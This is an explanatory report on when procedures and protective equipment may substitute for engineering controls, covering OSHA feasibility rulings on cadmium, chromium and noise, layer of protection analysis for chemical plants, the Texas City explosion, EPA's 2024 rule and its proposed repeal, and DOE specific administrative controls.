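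The 1992 cadmium standard shows how OSHA combines engineering controls with respirators. It limits workers' exposure to 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. For some processes that could not reach this level through engineering, OSHA set a separate limit of 15 or 50 micrograms for the workplace air and required respirators to reduce workers' exposure the rest of the way to 5. At 50 micrograms, the respirators must provide a tenfold reduction. OSHA also applied the separate limits to industries where compliance would otherwise have cost 20 per cent or more of profits. Employers cannot count respirators towards meeting the workplace air limit, so they cannot use better respirators to make up for poorer ventilation.

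OSHA does not count respirators when it calculates how low an exposure limit can feasibly be, so the limit can be higher than the one workers could meet by wearing them. For hexavalent chromium, OSHA proposed 1 microgram but chose 5 in 2006, because engineering and work practices could not achieve 1 in a substantial number of operations. At 5 micrograms, it expected 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years of exposure, a risk it called "clearly significant". Under the lower limit, 9.5 per cent of exposed workers would have needed respirators, compared with 3.5 per cent under the limit OSHA chose.

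*OSHA's Feasibility Policy* infers from such cases that either the exclusion is unlawful or OSHA has more discretion over the word "feasible" than most people realise. OSHA has reasons to be cautious about requiring respirators, which are uncomfortable and make it harder to talk and work. When it set the cadmium limit, it was reluctant to make many more people wear them full time. But the cadmium arrangement suggests a way to keep the engineering requirement without accepting all of the remaining risk. OSHA could require engineering controls to reduce exposure to 5 micrograms and respirators to reduce it further to 1. It did something similar for the painting of large aircraft parts, where engineering controls must reach 25 micrograms and respirators cover the remaining reduction to 5.

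### The dispute over noise

The noise rule also uses the word "feasible", but OSHA adopted the rule in 1971 from an older standard for government contractors, so employers could argue that the cotton dust decision did not apply to it.

The argument first took place before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent tribunal that hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations. OSHA (2010) recounts the Commission's repeated changes of position. In 1976 it held that feasibility required weighing all the costs and benefits. The following year it applied this test to the food company Castle & Cooke. Engineering controls would have brought the noise in the company's plants within the limits, but the Commission judged them not worth their cost because the hearing loss they would prevent was not life-threatening or, in most cases, seriously debilitating. A federal appeals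 court upheld that result in November 1982. A month later, in OSHRC's *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), the Commission followed the Supreme Court's reading of "feasible" and abandoned the balancing test. It restored the test in 1984, though the two commissioners in the majority disagreed about the reasons for doing so.

OSHA had meanwhile adapted to the appeals court's decision. From December 1983, its inspectors could cite an employer for failing to use engineering or administrative controls only if the noise was so loud, at around 100 dBA, that even the best protectors would not reliably reduce it to an acceptable level, or if the controls cost less than a hearing conservation programme. Such programmes, which consist of noise monitoring, hearing tests, protectors and training, are almost always cheaper than the controls, so OSHA rarely issued citations. In 2010 it acknowledged that economists would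 call its policy a least-cost test, because it compares the costs of the two methods without counting the value of the hearing that the better one would save.

In October 2010 OSHA proposed to return to the ordinary meaning of "feasible". Controls would be economically feasible unless their cost threatened the employer's ability to stay in business. An employer in danger only because it had fallen behind the rest of its industry on safety would not qualify for this exception. OSHA relied on a 1991 Supreme Court decision that the Secretary of Labor, not the Commission, has the authority to interpret OSHA's standards. It also argued that the existing policy reversed the rule's order of preference, because employers could choose hearing protectors even where engineering controls were affordable and effective. In December OSHA added that more than 125,000 workers had suffered significant, permanent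 hearing loss since 2004.

In *Investigating OSHA's Regulatory Agenda and Job Creation*, Holmes (2011) put the employers' case to Congress for the US Chamber of Commerce. She argued that the cotton dust decision concerned how far OSHA must reduce an exposure, whereas the noise dispute concerned which method an employer must use to reach a fixed level. She also accused OSHA of reversing 25 years of practice without estimating the cost or offering data to show that engineering protected hearing better, and pointed out that recorded cases of hearing loss were falling.

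Her complaint about evidence was fair, because reviewers have found no controlled workplace study of engineering controls for noise. But the falling number of cases does not settle the matter, because it does not show how many more cases engineering would have prevented. OSHA had the better argument on the text, since the rule itself ranks the methods and allows an employer to turn to hearing protectors only if feasible controls fail to reach the limit.

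The poultry industry made a more practical objection. The U.S. Poultry & Egg Association's *Proposed Official Interpretation of Workplace Noise Exposure Controls* (2011) describes a plant where $100,000 of engineering controls would lower the average noise level from 97 to 94 dBA. Workers would still need hearing protectors, and if those blocked 25 decibels, the controls would lower the level at the ear from 72 to 69, both of which are safe. The association also objected that a profitable firm would have to pay for controls while a struggling competitor with the same noise could avoid them. It added that sound-dampening materials may not survive the cleaning that food safety rules require in poultry plants.

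The $100,000 looks wasted only if everyone wears the protectors properly all day. OSHA's limits allow three hours a day at 97 dBA and, by the formula behind them, about four and a half at 94. A worker who leaves the earplugs out for four hours would exceed the limit at 97 dBA but not at 94, the level with engineering controls. The three-decibel reduction is therefore most valuable when the protectors fail, a possibility the association left out of its calculation. Whether the reduction is worth $100,000 depends on how many people work there and how often they go without protection, neither of which OSHA had to consider under the 1983 policy.

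Some specialists supported OSHA. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NHCA Defends OSHA's Noise Exposure Change* (2010), the National Hearing Conservation Association pointed out that the duty applied only above an eight-hour average of 90 dBA, so it would affect fewer workers than critics feared. In ISHN's *Hearing advocates defend OSHA noise reg*, the association's former president Rick Neitzel called the earlier policy "legally questionable" and said the outcry should have come when OSHA adopted it.

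OSHA withdrew the proposal on 19 January 2011. Its head, David Michaels, had met that month with the offices of Senators Olympia Snowe and Joseph Lieberman, who sat on the Senate's small business committee. Michaels said in *US Department of Labor's OSHA withdraws proposed interpretation on occupational noise* that the problem needed more public outreach and far more resources than OSHA had expected. He also said he was sensitive to the costs, but he did not concede that the employers had read the rule correctly.

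The withdrawal left the 1983 policy in place. That policy had given employers a nearly free choice between barriers and earplugs below about 100 dBA, although nobody had amended the rule or shown that earplugs were equivalent. Minnesota uses a lower threshold, and its inspectors do not accept hearing protectors as the control above 92 dBA if engineering controls may be feasible.

### Variances: proving that another method is as safe

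An employer who wants OSHA to recognise an equivalent measure can apply for a permanent variance under section 6(d) of the Act. The employer must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that its method will keep the workplace as safe and healthful as compliance would. Cost and feasibility do not decide the application. The employer must also notify its employees, who can ask for a hearing. OSHA can revoke or modify the variance after six months.

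One variance let people take over a task from an automatic device. Workers who repair the cutting head of a tunnel-boring machine sometimes work in compressed air, and must then return to normal pressure slowly to avoid decompression illness. OSHA's 1971 rule requires automatic controls to regulate the decompression. In 2014 OSHA allowed Tully/OHL USA, a joint venture digging a water tunnel under New York Harbor, to have a trained attendant control it by hand, directly supervised by a specialist in compressed-air work.

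Besides using an attendant, the contractor replaced OSHA's old decompression schedules with French ones from 1992, which bring workers back to normal pressure in stages and have them breathe oxygen. Experience indicated that the French schedules caused less illness. OSHA attached conditions on training, supervision and injury reporting. The case supports the claim that a well-supervised procedure with a better schedule can match an automatic device with a worse one, but it doesn't show that an attendant is as reliable as an automatic controller running the same schedule.

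The Act separately allows a temporary variance for employers who cannot meet a new standard by the date it takes effect because they lack the staff, equipment or time for construction. They must take all available steps to protect workers in the meantime and have a programme for complying as quickly as possible. The first variance order can last at most a year.

### British and European versions

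British law gives cost more weight than the cotton dust decision does. Under regulation 7 of the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 (COSHH), employers must prevent exposure or, where that is not "reasonably practicable", control it adequately. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that such wording excuses an employer only if the burden of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer may therefore leave out a control it can afford if the cost far exceeds the benefit.

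Where prevention is not reasonably practicable, regulation 7 lists measures in order of priority. The design of work processes and engineering controls come first, followed by control at source, which covers ventilation and "appropriate organisational measures". Protective equipment comes last, and the employer must provide it in addition to the other measures, not in place of them. For carcinogens, the employer must also totally enclose the process unless that is not reasonably practicable.

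The EU's directive on carcinogens, 2004/37/EC, is stricter. An employer must replace a carcinogen if technically possible, and otherwise use it in a closed system if technically possible. If neither is possible, the employer must reduce exposure as far as technically possible and stay within any legal limit. These tests do not include cost. If the workshop's solvent were a carcinogen, the owner who could not afford the enclosure would have a defence under OSHA's 2010 reading of "feasible", but under the directive he would have to build it or stop using the solvent.

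The directive also limits how long protective equipment may substitute for engineering controls. When maintenance or similar work may sharply increase exposure and the employer has exhausted the technical means of limiting it, workers must wear protective equipment, but not permanently and only for the strict minimum of time necessary. In the United States, by contrast, a welder or painter may wear a respirator for an entire career if engineering controls never become feasible.

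Two proposals from July 2025 would not change these priorities. The European Commission proposed new limits under the directive for exposure to cobalt, polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons and the solvent 1,4-dioxane. OSHA proposed to drop the medical evaluation that workers must have before they wear disposable filtering masks or loose-fitting powered respirators. That would make a respirator programme cheaper to run, but it would not let employers rely on respirators in more situations.

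## Chemical plants: when an operator's response counts as a layer of protection

Workplace law lets an employer use a weaker control when a stronger one is infeasible. Chemical engineers can instead decide by estimating how often an accident would happen under each arrangement of controls. If a plant would still meet its safety target with an operator's response in place of an automatic device, the response may count as a layer of protection. The usual method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), gives an operator's response limited credit under strict conditions.

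### Inherent, passive, active and procedural measures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates about 11,500 facilities that hold large quantities of toxic or flammable substances. Its rules for them, eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, use chemical engineers' four kinds of safety measure. For refineries and chemical manufacturers, the rules rank the four kinds in the order below.

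| Measure | How it works | Example for a tank that might overflow | Nearest of the five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safer design | Less of the substance, a safer substance, milder conditions or a simpler process | Storing a less flammable solvent | Elimination and substitution |
| Passive | No human, mechanical or other energy input | A dike around the tank | Engineering |
| Active | Powered equipment that detects a problem and responds | A valve that shuts automatically | Engineering |
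| Procedural | Policies, instructions, training and emergency response | A rule against filling the tank to the top | Administrative |

The match with the five levels is weakest at the top, at elimination and substitution. Halving a plant's stock of solvent makes its design inherently safer but neither eliminates nor replaces the solvent.

Alarms are harder to classify, because EPA counts them as active measures even though an alarm, like the siren in the solvent workshop, depends on someone's response. A plant that lists the alarm as an active measure and the operator's response as a procedural one appears to have two safeguards, but neither would prevent an overflow without the other. LOPA avoids this double counting by treating the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve as a single layer.

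### A tank overfill, step by step

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the standard guide to LOPA in 2001. Suppose an analyst applies the method to a depot that receives flammable solvent by pipeline and stores it in a large tank.

She starts by choosing a scenario with one cause and one consequence. Here the tank's level gauge sticks, so the control system keeps the inlet open, and the solvent overflows and gives off a flammable vapour cloud. An operator could cause the same overflow by sending a delivery to the wrong tank, but that is a separate scenario because different controls might stop it.

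Next she sets the frequency of the initiating event. Analysts commonly assume that an ordinary control loop fails about once in ten years, or 0.1 per year.

She then lists every control that might prevent the overflow and decides which are independent protection layers. An independent protection layer can stop the accident sequence by itself. It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer that receives credit. It must also be effective, meaning big enough and fast enough to prevent this particular consequence, and auditable, meaning that someone can check through tests or records that it performs as claimed.

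| Candidate | Assessment | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| High-level cut-off in the ordinary control system | Reads the gauge that has stuck | No credit |
| Operator stops the pump when an alarm with its own sensor sounds | Passes, under the conditions described below | 0.1 |
| Automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve | Passes if the depot tests it regularly | 0.01 |
| Dike around the tank | Holds the liquid but not the vapour | No credit |
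| Training and warning signs | Cannot stop an overflow by themselves | No credit |

Finally, she multiplies the initiating frequency by the failure probabilities of the layers that passed:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one overflow in 10,000 years. If the company's target for an accident this severe is also one in 10,000 years, the depot meets it with no margin.

A control that gets no credit can still be worth having. Training, for instance, makes the operator's response more reliable, but it gets no separate credit because the 0.1 probability of failure already applies to a trained operator. The dike would get credit in a scenario where the harm came from liquid running into a river.

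### When a response to an alarm earns credit

The 0.1 in the table is the usual credit for an operator's response, and it covers the sensor, alarm and stop switch as well as the operator. If the sensor and alarm fail on 2 per cent of demands and the pump's stop switch on 1 per cent, the operator must fail on no more than about 7 per cent for the layer to earn that credit. A practised person can manage that in calm conditions. But judging by the human error data discussed earlier, time pressure and a poor display can raise the operator's failure rate well above 10 per cent, so an analyst cannot assume 0.1 just because a procedure exists.

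Analysts rarely claim a probability of failure below 0.1 for an operator's response. Many alarms run through the plant's ordinary control system, and under the international standard IEC 61511, a plant can claim no more than a tenfold risk reduction from a layer that depends on such a system. Analysts reserve 0.01 for unusual cases, such as a slow upset that shows up on several instruments and leaves the staff a day or more to respond.

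The operator's response can be credited with a failure probability as low as 0.1 only if the initiating failure has not disabled the alarm's sensor and someone is always present to notice the alarm. The alarm must also stand out, because an operator who faces fifty alarms in ten minutes may miss the one that matters. The response should be a simple action in a written procedure, since operators are more likely to make a mistake if they must first work out what is wrong. The depot also has to test the alarm, train and drill the operators, and keep records of both.

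The operator must also have enough time. Suppose the solvent rises by 2 centimetres a minute and the alarm sounds when it is 50 centimetres below the rim, which gives the operator 25 minutes. If the operator takes 5 minutes to notice and confirm the alarm, 10 to walk to the pump and 3 to stop it, the response takes 18 minutes and is fast enough. If the depot later doubles the pumping rate, the solvent reaches the rim in 12.5 minutes, before the operator can stop the pump. The response then no longer counts as a layer of protection, even though the alarm, the procedure and the operator are the same.

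The operator's response must not share equipment with the automatic shut-off either. If both rely on the same inlet valve, both fail if it sticks. At this depot the shut-off closes a valve and the operator stops the pump, so each can work without the other.

### Replacing the shut-off with a second procedure

Now suppose the depot's manager wants to avoid the cost of the automatic shut-off. He proposes that the operator who answers the alarm should also check the tank level every half hour during a delivery and stop the pump if it is too high. He claims 0.1 for each procedure:

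0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year

Even if the analyst accepts both credits, the depot can expect an overflow once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as the target allows. A single procedure with a credit of 0.1 cannot match the shut-off, which would fail once in a hundred demands.

The analyst should not accept both credits, because the same person carries out both procedures. If he has fallen asleep, left his post or wrongly concluded that the tank is nearly empty, he will probably miss the alarm as well as the check. The second procedure may help a little, but it isn't an independent layer. With credit for one response, the calculation becomes:

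0.1 per year × 0.1 = 0.01 per year

| Arrangement | Expected years between overflows |
|---|---|
| Alarm response and automatic shut-off | 10,000 |
| Alarm response and level check, credited separately | 1,000 |
| Alarm response and level check by the same operator, credited once | 100 |

On paper, the manager could close some of the gap by having a second operator also check the level, using a separate gauge. That might justify a failure probability of 0.1 for each person and bring the figure back to 1,000 years. A third person would bring it to 10,000, but only if the three never failed from a common cause, such as a short-staffed night shift.

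The 0.01 failure probability assumed for the shut-off holds only if the depot keeps testing the device, so an analyst who scrutinises the procedure should also ask for the test records.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit that made petrol components. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, the pressure in the tower rose too high and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack. The explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. All the dead were in or around work trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the release.

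The tower was 170 feet tall. For more than three hours the operators pumped liquid in without drawing any off, contrary to the start-up instructions. The level indicator could measure only near the bottom, and it showed the level falling while the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower had no automatic device to stop the flow, so preventing an overfill depended on the operators' attention.

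The Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded early on that BP should not have started the tower. In *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident*, it reported that the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. Earlier start-ups had also repeatedly produced high liquid levels and pressures.

BP's own investigation named its staff's failure to follow procedures as a critical factor in the explosion, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The Board went on to examine why they had failed, and its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that the start-up procedure lacked sufficient instructions and did not reflect how people actually worked. It also found that staffing, operator training and the handover between shifts were inadequate, that the control room's computer display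 was poor, and that fatigue impaired the operators' performance.

In LOPA terms, BP could have listed the start-up procedure, the level reading and the alarm as three safeguards. But the procedure and the reading relied on the same operators and the same faulty indicator, so together they could have counted as at most one layer of protection. None of the three should have counted that day, because the indicator and the alarm were both out of order.

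An automatic shut-off with its own sensor could have stopped the flow without waiting for anyone to notice. It would still have needed better maintenance than the refinery gave its other instruments, and a refinery that was started with a broken alarm might also have been started with a broken shut-off. The Board found deficiencies in both the maintenance of equipment and the running of the start-up. The case therefore supports installing a separate engineered layer and not starting up unless it works.

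The relief system, an engineered control, was another weak point even though it worked as designed. The tower's safety valves opened and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum whose stack vented to the open air near occupied trailers. Control Engineering's *Texas City refinery accident investigation* lists the continued use of this equipment when inherently safer options were available among BP's critical factors.

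### What EPA's 2024 rule requires

EPA's Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention rule, published in March 2024, requires refineries and chemical manufacturers to consider safer alternatives in the order of preference given above and to document the results. They must also put at least one safeguard in place for processes within a mile of another regulated refinery or chemical plant, processes that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis, and refinery units that use hydrofluoric acid to make petrol components.

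For these processes, the owner must implement an inherently safer design, a passive measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive measure would. A procedure can therefore be part of such a combination, but it cannot replace a practicable passive measure on its own.

The rule does not prescribe a method for comparing the risk reductions, but LOPA can be used. Analysts often credit a dike with a failure probability of 0.01 in a scenario where spilled liquid does the harm. A basic automatic shut-off and an independent alarm response, each with a failure probability of 0.1, would together also give 0.01. The two arrangements look equivalent for an overfill, but only the dike would contain the liquid if the tank cracked. An owner who compares them in only one scenario can overlook the protection a passive barrier gives in others.

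A second route resembles the infeasibility exception in workplace law. If no passive measure is practicable and the owner does not adopt an inherently safer design, one active measure is enough. If no active measure is practicable either, the owner must implement at least one procedural measure. "Practicability" includes economic factors, but the owner must satisfy the regulator with evidence, and higher costs or lower profits cannot be the only reason for rejecting a measure.

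California went further for its oil refineries in 2017, after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Its rules introduced a "hierarchy of hazard controls analysis", in which a team works down the hierarchy for each hazard and recommends the highest-ranked measures that are feasible. A refinery that rejects a recommendation as infeasible must justify this in writing, and cost alone is not enough. If it prefers another safeguard, it must document that the alternative protects at least as well. It must also assess its safeguards with LOPA or a similar method.

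California's approach is stricter because a refinery must explain in writing each step down the hierarchy, while one qualifying measure can satisfy the federal rule. Inspectors can then check those reasons. Having to write them also makes it harder to choose a procedure without considering the alternatives, though a refinery can still document a weak argument thoroughly.

### The proposal to repeal the federal duties

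In February 2026 EPA proposed to remove the requirement to implement a safeguard and to limit the required analysis of safer alternatives to newly built processes in the programme's most demanding category. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) reported that EPA expected to publish a final rule late in the year. The 2024 requirements were still in the regulations in June 2026, but plants do not have to comply until 10 May 2027, so EPA may repeal them before then. More litigation is likely, because industry, states or environmental groups have challenged each recent version of the rule, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

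Industry critics say the 2024 rule duplicates OSHA's process safety standard. The law firm Williams Mullen reports that some also think it exceeds EPA's powers under the Clean Air Act. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA now accepts much of the case against its rule. It argues that owners are best placed to choose their safeguards, that several layers of protection may work as well as some inherently safer technologies, and that a new process can introduce new hazards. It would rather use inspections and enforcement against plants with poor records.

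The argument about layers is sound in principle, and LOPA is designed to test it. But the 2024 rule already lets an owner use layers instead of a passive measure if they provide equivalent protection. The proposal would remove both the duty to install the passive measure and the duty to show that the alternative is equivalent.

EPA's cost argument is stronger. The agency estimates that the safeguards, with the analysis needed to choose them, would cost the affected plants $208.9 million a year. Accidents at those plants cost an average of $277.6 million a year between 2014 and 2023, so the rule would have to prevent about three-quarters of that damage to cover its cost. EPA knows of no data suggesting that it would prevent that much. However, the accident figure leaves out some kinds of damage that EPA did not express in dollars.

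The agency also points out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and that most accidents with effects beyond the plant boundary happened at facilities the implementation duty would not cover. The second point is misleading without the number of facilities. The duty would cover 662 of 11,510 facilities (about 6 per cent), but those 662 had 91 of the 335 accidents with effects beyond the boundary (27 per cent), about six times as many per facility as the rest. Part of the difference arises because a recent accident is one of the ways a facility comes under the duty.

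Hydrofluoric acid raises the same issue more acutely. It can kill at 30 parts per million, and EPA acknowledges that refineries have successfully used potentially safer alternatives. Modifying or replacing a unit that uses the acid can cost between $50 million and $900 million. EPA found that six of the 43 refineries with these units accounted for 89 per cent of the group's accident costs over ten years, and inferred that most of the others were managing the risk effectively. But when severe accidents are rare, a few unlucky plants will account for most of the cost even if every plant is equally dangerous.

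Safety advocates emphasise the number of people exposed, and Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* says more than 175 million Americans live under the threat of a chemical disaster. That figure shows how much could be at stake, but not whether a particular safeguard would reduce the danger. The case for requiring safeguards rests more on EPA's reasoning in 2024. According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, EPA thought companies gave too much weight to initial costs and so neglected safer and more reliable measures. A company might also invest too little in safeguards because its neighbours would bear part of the harm from a release.

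Neither side has good evidence on whether such rules prevent accidents. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with similar requirements were no lower than the national rate. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey, one of those places, had too few accidents in the relevant industries (between zero and two a year) to support a conclusion.

The accident record is even less informative about the worst events. A ten-year record of the 662 facilities covers about 6,620 facility-years of operation. If each facility had a one in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic release, the record would have a roughly even chance of containing none. A plant that relied on procedures could have a much higher risk than that and still have no such release on its record, so an analyst has to examine the layers of protection themselves.

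## Nuclear facilities: when a procedure may stand in for a safety system

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees the laboratories and plants that make, process and store material for the country's nuclear weapons. There too, a record without severe accidents is weak evidence of safety, so the contractor that runs a facility must write a safety analysis that DOE must approve. The analysis identifies possible accidents and the controls against them. In it, the contractor may rely on a procedure where it would normally rely on equipment, but DOE then expects the contractor to design, test and maintain the procedure much as it would the equipment.

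The Department of Energy (DOE) uses the term "specific administrative control" for a procedure that stands in for a safety system. *Specific Administrative Controls* (DOE-STD-1186, 2016) defines it as a procedure that prevents or mitigates an accident and has a function that would make a piece of equipment "safety class" or "safety significant". Safety-class equipment limits the public's exposure to radioactive material, while safety-significant equipment protects workers or adds substantially to the layers of protection.

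### Six steps, with procedures at the bottom

DOE's order of preference applies after a facility has reduced its hazardous material as far as it can. It ranks equipment above procedures, prevention above mitigation, and passive equipment above active equipment. The examples below are for a building that stores drums of plutonium waste.

| Rank | Type of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preventive, passive equipment | Drums strong enough to survive a fall |
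| 2 | Preventive, active equipment | Sprinklers that put out a fire before it reaches the drums |
| 3 | Mitigative, passive equipment | Walls that hold in contaminated smoke |
| 4 | Mitigative, active equipment | An alarm system that shuts dampers after a release |
| 5 | Preventive procedure | A ban on fuel cans near the drums |
| 6 | Mitigative procedure | An instruction to take shelter after a release |

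DOE makes one exception to the order, preferring active confinement ventilation to passive confinement even though the fans need power. Every building leaks a little, and a fire heats the air inside and pushes it out through the gaps. Fans keep the pressure inside lower than outside, so air flows in through the gaps instead, and filters clean it before it leaves.

DOE's preference for equipment over procedures outweighs its preference for preventing accidents over limiting their damage. It therefore ranks equipment that only limits the damage above a procedure that would prevent the accident altogether, because human performance is uncertain. For example, a ban on fuel near the drums fails if someone leaves a fuel can beside them, but the filters would still work.

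### What the safety board found in 2002

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent federal agency that reviews safety at DOE's weapons sites. In December 2002 it sent DOE Recommendation 2002-3, on administrative controls (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2002). The Board accepted DOE's order of preference and agreed that procedures were sometimes appropriate, even against accidents that could expose the public to more radiation than DOE's guideline. But it objected that contractors did not hold important procedures to the standards they applied to equipment, and it gave three examples.

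At Los Alamos in New Mexico, a new line for recovering plutonium-238 relied heavily on procedures instead of engineered controls. The process used acid to wash plutonium off a resin, and the resin could react violently if the acid was too strong or the resin dried out. Some procedures governed how workers mixed the acid and checked the resin for dryness. But the laboratory had planned to start the line without putting many of its procedures into the facility's technical safety requirements, the binding operating limits that DOE approves.

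At the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, one wing of a building needed 21 administrative controls against fire during testing and restart, including controls on solvents, ignition sources and the storage of combustible materials. The contractor had not always updated them when plans or equipment changed, and compliance was poor. Nobody had a programme for checking periodically that the controls still worked, so all 21 could have failed for the same reason. The Board noted that a fire suppression system could replace many of them.

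The Savannah River Site in South Carolina limited combustible material near some process tanks to the equivalent of 400 pounds of wood, but the site's procedure for controlling combustibles did not cover that area. When the contractor checked, it found that the area might contain as much as 5,670 pounds, 14 times the limit. That was enough for a fire of about 1,200°C, which could boil off the contents of the tanks. The contractor dropped the limit and restricted the plutonium in the tanks to 5.5 grams per litre, so that a fire would not have unacceptable consequences.

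The Board asked DOE to set requirements for five aspects of these procedures: design features that make them reliable, binding operating limits, training, periodic checks that they remain effective, and analysis of the causes when they fail. It also wanted DOE to evaluate all existing procedures of this kind against the new requirements.

The Department of Energy (2003) accepted the recommendation seven weeks later. Its review of existing rules, *DOE Requirements and Guidance Use of Administrative Controls for Specific Safety Functions* (2003), found that the general regulations were broad enough but that the guidance had not anticipated how far sites would rely on procedures. One guide covered the order of preference only for equipment. Another, DOE-STD-3009, mostly advised contractors to keep detailed descriptions of such procedures out of the binding requirements and, where possible, to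 cover the procedures through commitments to general safety programmes. The department's guidance had therefore encouraged some of the vagueness the Board objected to.

DOE introduced the term "specific administrative control" in 2003 and issued the first edition of DOE-STD-1186 in 2004. It then assessed its existing controls against the standard and upgraded them where necessary. The Department of Energy's chronology of the correspondence, *Recommendation 2002-3, Requirements for the Design, Implementation, and Maintenance of Administrative Controls*, shows that DOE proposed closing the matter in January 2007 but the Board did not close it until October 2013. According to ExchangeMonitor (2014), a trade publication, DOE based its final request partly on reviews that verified proper implementation. Such reviews can show that sites followed the new standard, but they do not measure whether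 the procedures fail less often than before.

The 2016 edition drew on lessons from the upgrade and aligned the standard with newer DOE documents that clarified the order of preference and the importance of supporting equipment. Contractors did not have to review controls that DOE had already approved, but they were advised to consider applying the new edition when revising them.

### Conditions for accepting a procedure

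DOE's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The condition that most restricts the use of procedures is only a recommendation.

| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| Adequate engineered controls are not readily available | Recommended |
| The safety analysis gives a technical basis for choosing a procedure over equipment | Required |
| The safety analysis describes the procedure's specific safety function | Required |
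| The contractor evaluates human factors, including time, if an operator must act | Required |
| Supporting equipment has a matching safety classification | Required, but existing facilities may justify exceptions |
| The contractor verifies the procedure before operation and periodically afterwards | Required |

The Department of Energy allows a facility to rely on a procedure when safety equipment is degraded or out of service, too costly to install, or impractical because the facility will soon close. A procedure that stands in for broken equipment is a compensatory measure, but one that a contractor adopts to avoid the cost of equipment may be permanent. Existing facilities with an approved safety analysis may weigh the costs and benefits of changing their hardware. An American employer could not have used such a comparison to avoid the cotton dust standard.

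The contractor should explain which engineered options it considered and why it rejected them, so that the DOE official who approves the analysis can judge the choice. If the analysis relies entirely on procedures even though equipment could plausibly do the job, the contractor should also consider upgrades. California's refineries must likewise explain their choices in writing.

For any operator action, the contractor must assess how clear and difficult the task is, whether the indicators and alarms are easy to use, and how much stress the operator would face from noise, heat, protective clothing and time pressure. It must also consider whether the accident could make the operator's work area dangerous, and whether there is enough time to do the task and recover from a mistake.

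Suppose a tank leaks 20 litres of radioactive solution a minute into a tray that holds 600 litres. The operator has 30 minutes to close the right valve before the tray overflows. If the task takes 12 minutes, she could close the wrong valve, notice, start again and still finish in 24. If the leak were twice as fast, she would have 15 minutes, enough only if she made no mistake. An analyst who compared 12 minutes with 15 would wrongly conclude that the procedure was adequate.

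A procedure depends on its supporting equipment, because an operator can't respond to a leak that the instruments fail to show. If a broken level gauge would defeat a safety-class procedure, the gauge must be safety class too, although at existing facilities the contractor may instead justify a lower classification. This requirement makes a procedure less attractive as a way to save money, since an owner who avoids buying an automatic valve may still have to buy a high-quality gauge, alarm and manual valve.

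Before operation and periodically afterwards, the contractor must verify that the procedure works. People who did not help write the procedure should do this, using methods such as dry runs, walk-throughs and emergency exercises. The procedure also becomes part of the technical safety requirements, so the contractor must report any violation to DOE and investigate the cause.

Where a procedure is the main protection for the public, DOE wants it to be redundant, independent and diverse as far as possible. For example, before transferring a solution containing fissile material, workers could add redundancy by taking two samples instead of one. If they send one sample to the laboratory and also measure the solution in the tank, a laboratory error cannot affect both results. A radiation monitor on the transfer pipe adds a different method.

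DOE acknowledges that, even with these precautions, procedures are generally less reliable than engineered controls. The contractor must show that its whole set of controls provides adequate protection, but it does not have to prove that a specific administrative control protects as well as the missing equipment would. This standard is lower than the one for an OSHA permanent variance.

### Why a whole programme earns no credit

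Department of Energy (DOE) facilities have general management programmes for training, maintenance, fire protection and similar subjects. These programmes support every other control, but DOE does not let a contractor designate a whole programme as a specific administrative control, because a programme's description does not include a specific safety function.

An inspector can check a specific limit, such as "no more than 400 pounds of combustibles in this room", and an analyst can estimate how often people will exceed it and what would happen if a fire then broke out. A general commitment to operate a fire protection programme allows almost any quantity of combustible material beside the tanks. Savannah River had a procedure for controlling combustibles, but it did not apply to the rooms where the safety analysis relied on it. Crediting the programme as a whole would have hidden that omission.

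A contractor can still turn one element of a programme, such as the 400-pound limit, into a specific administrative control. That control must then meet the conditions above. LOPA likewise gives no separate credit for training.

### Limits on the quantity of material

DOE recommends procedures for one purpose, to limit how much dangerous material a facility contains. Equipment cannot normally do this, because no passive or active device tracks the total plutonium in a building and blocks deliveries that would exceed the limit. A limit also reduces the hazard itself, because with less plutonium in the building, the worst possible release is smaller whichever barrier fails.

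Such a limit also requires no action from staff at the moment of danger. They measure and record each container beforehand, so when a fire starts, the extra plutonium is not there.

The standard includes a model limit for a waste store, measured in plutonium-equivalent curies. This unit expresses a mixture of radioactive materials as the amount of plutonium-239 with the same effect. The store may contain no more than 1,800 plutonium-equivalent curies, and each drum must contain less than 150. If staff find a drum at or above 150, they have an hour to stop moving containers within 10 feet of it and three weeks to remove it or bring it within the limit. If the store's total exceeds 1,800, they have an hour to stop accepting waste and three weeks to bring the total within the limit.

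A facility can set its operating limit below the quantity assumed in its safety analysis, for example at 90 per cent of it. If the analysis assumed 2,000 units, a limit of 1,800 would leave a margin of 200, so staff could overlook one full drum without invalidating the analysis. Where a contractor cannot justify allowing time to correct an excess, DOE uses a stricter form of limit under which any excess is immediately a violation.

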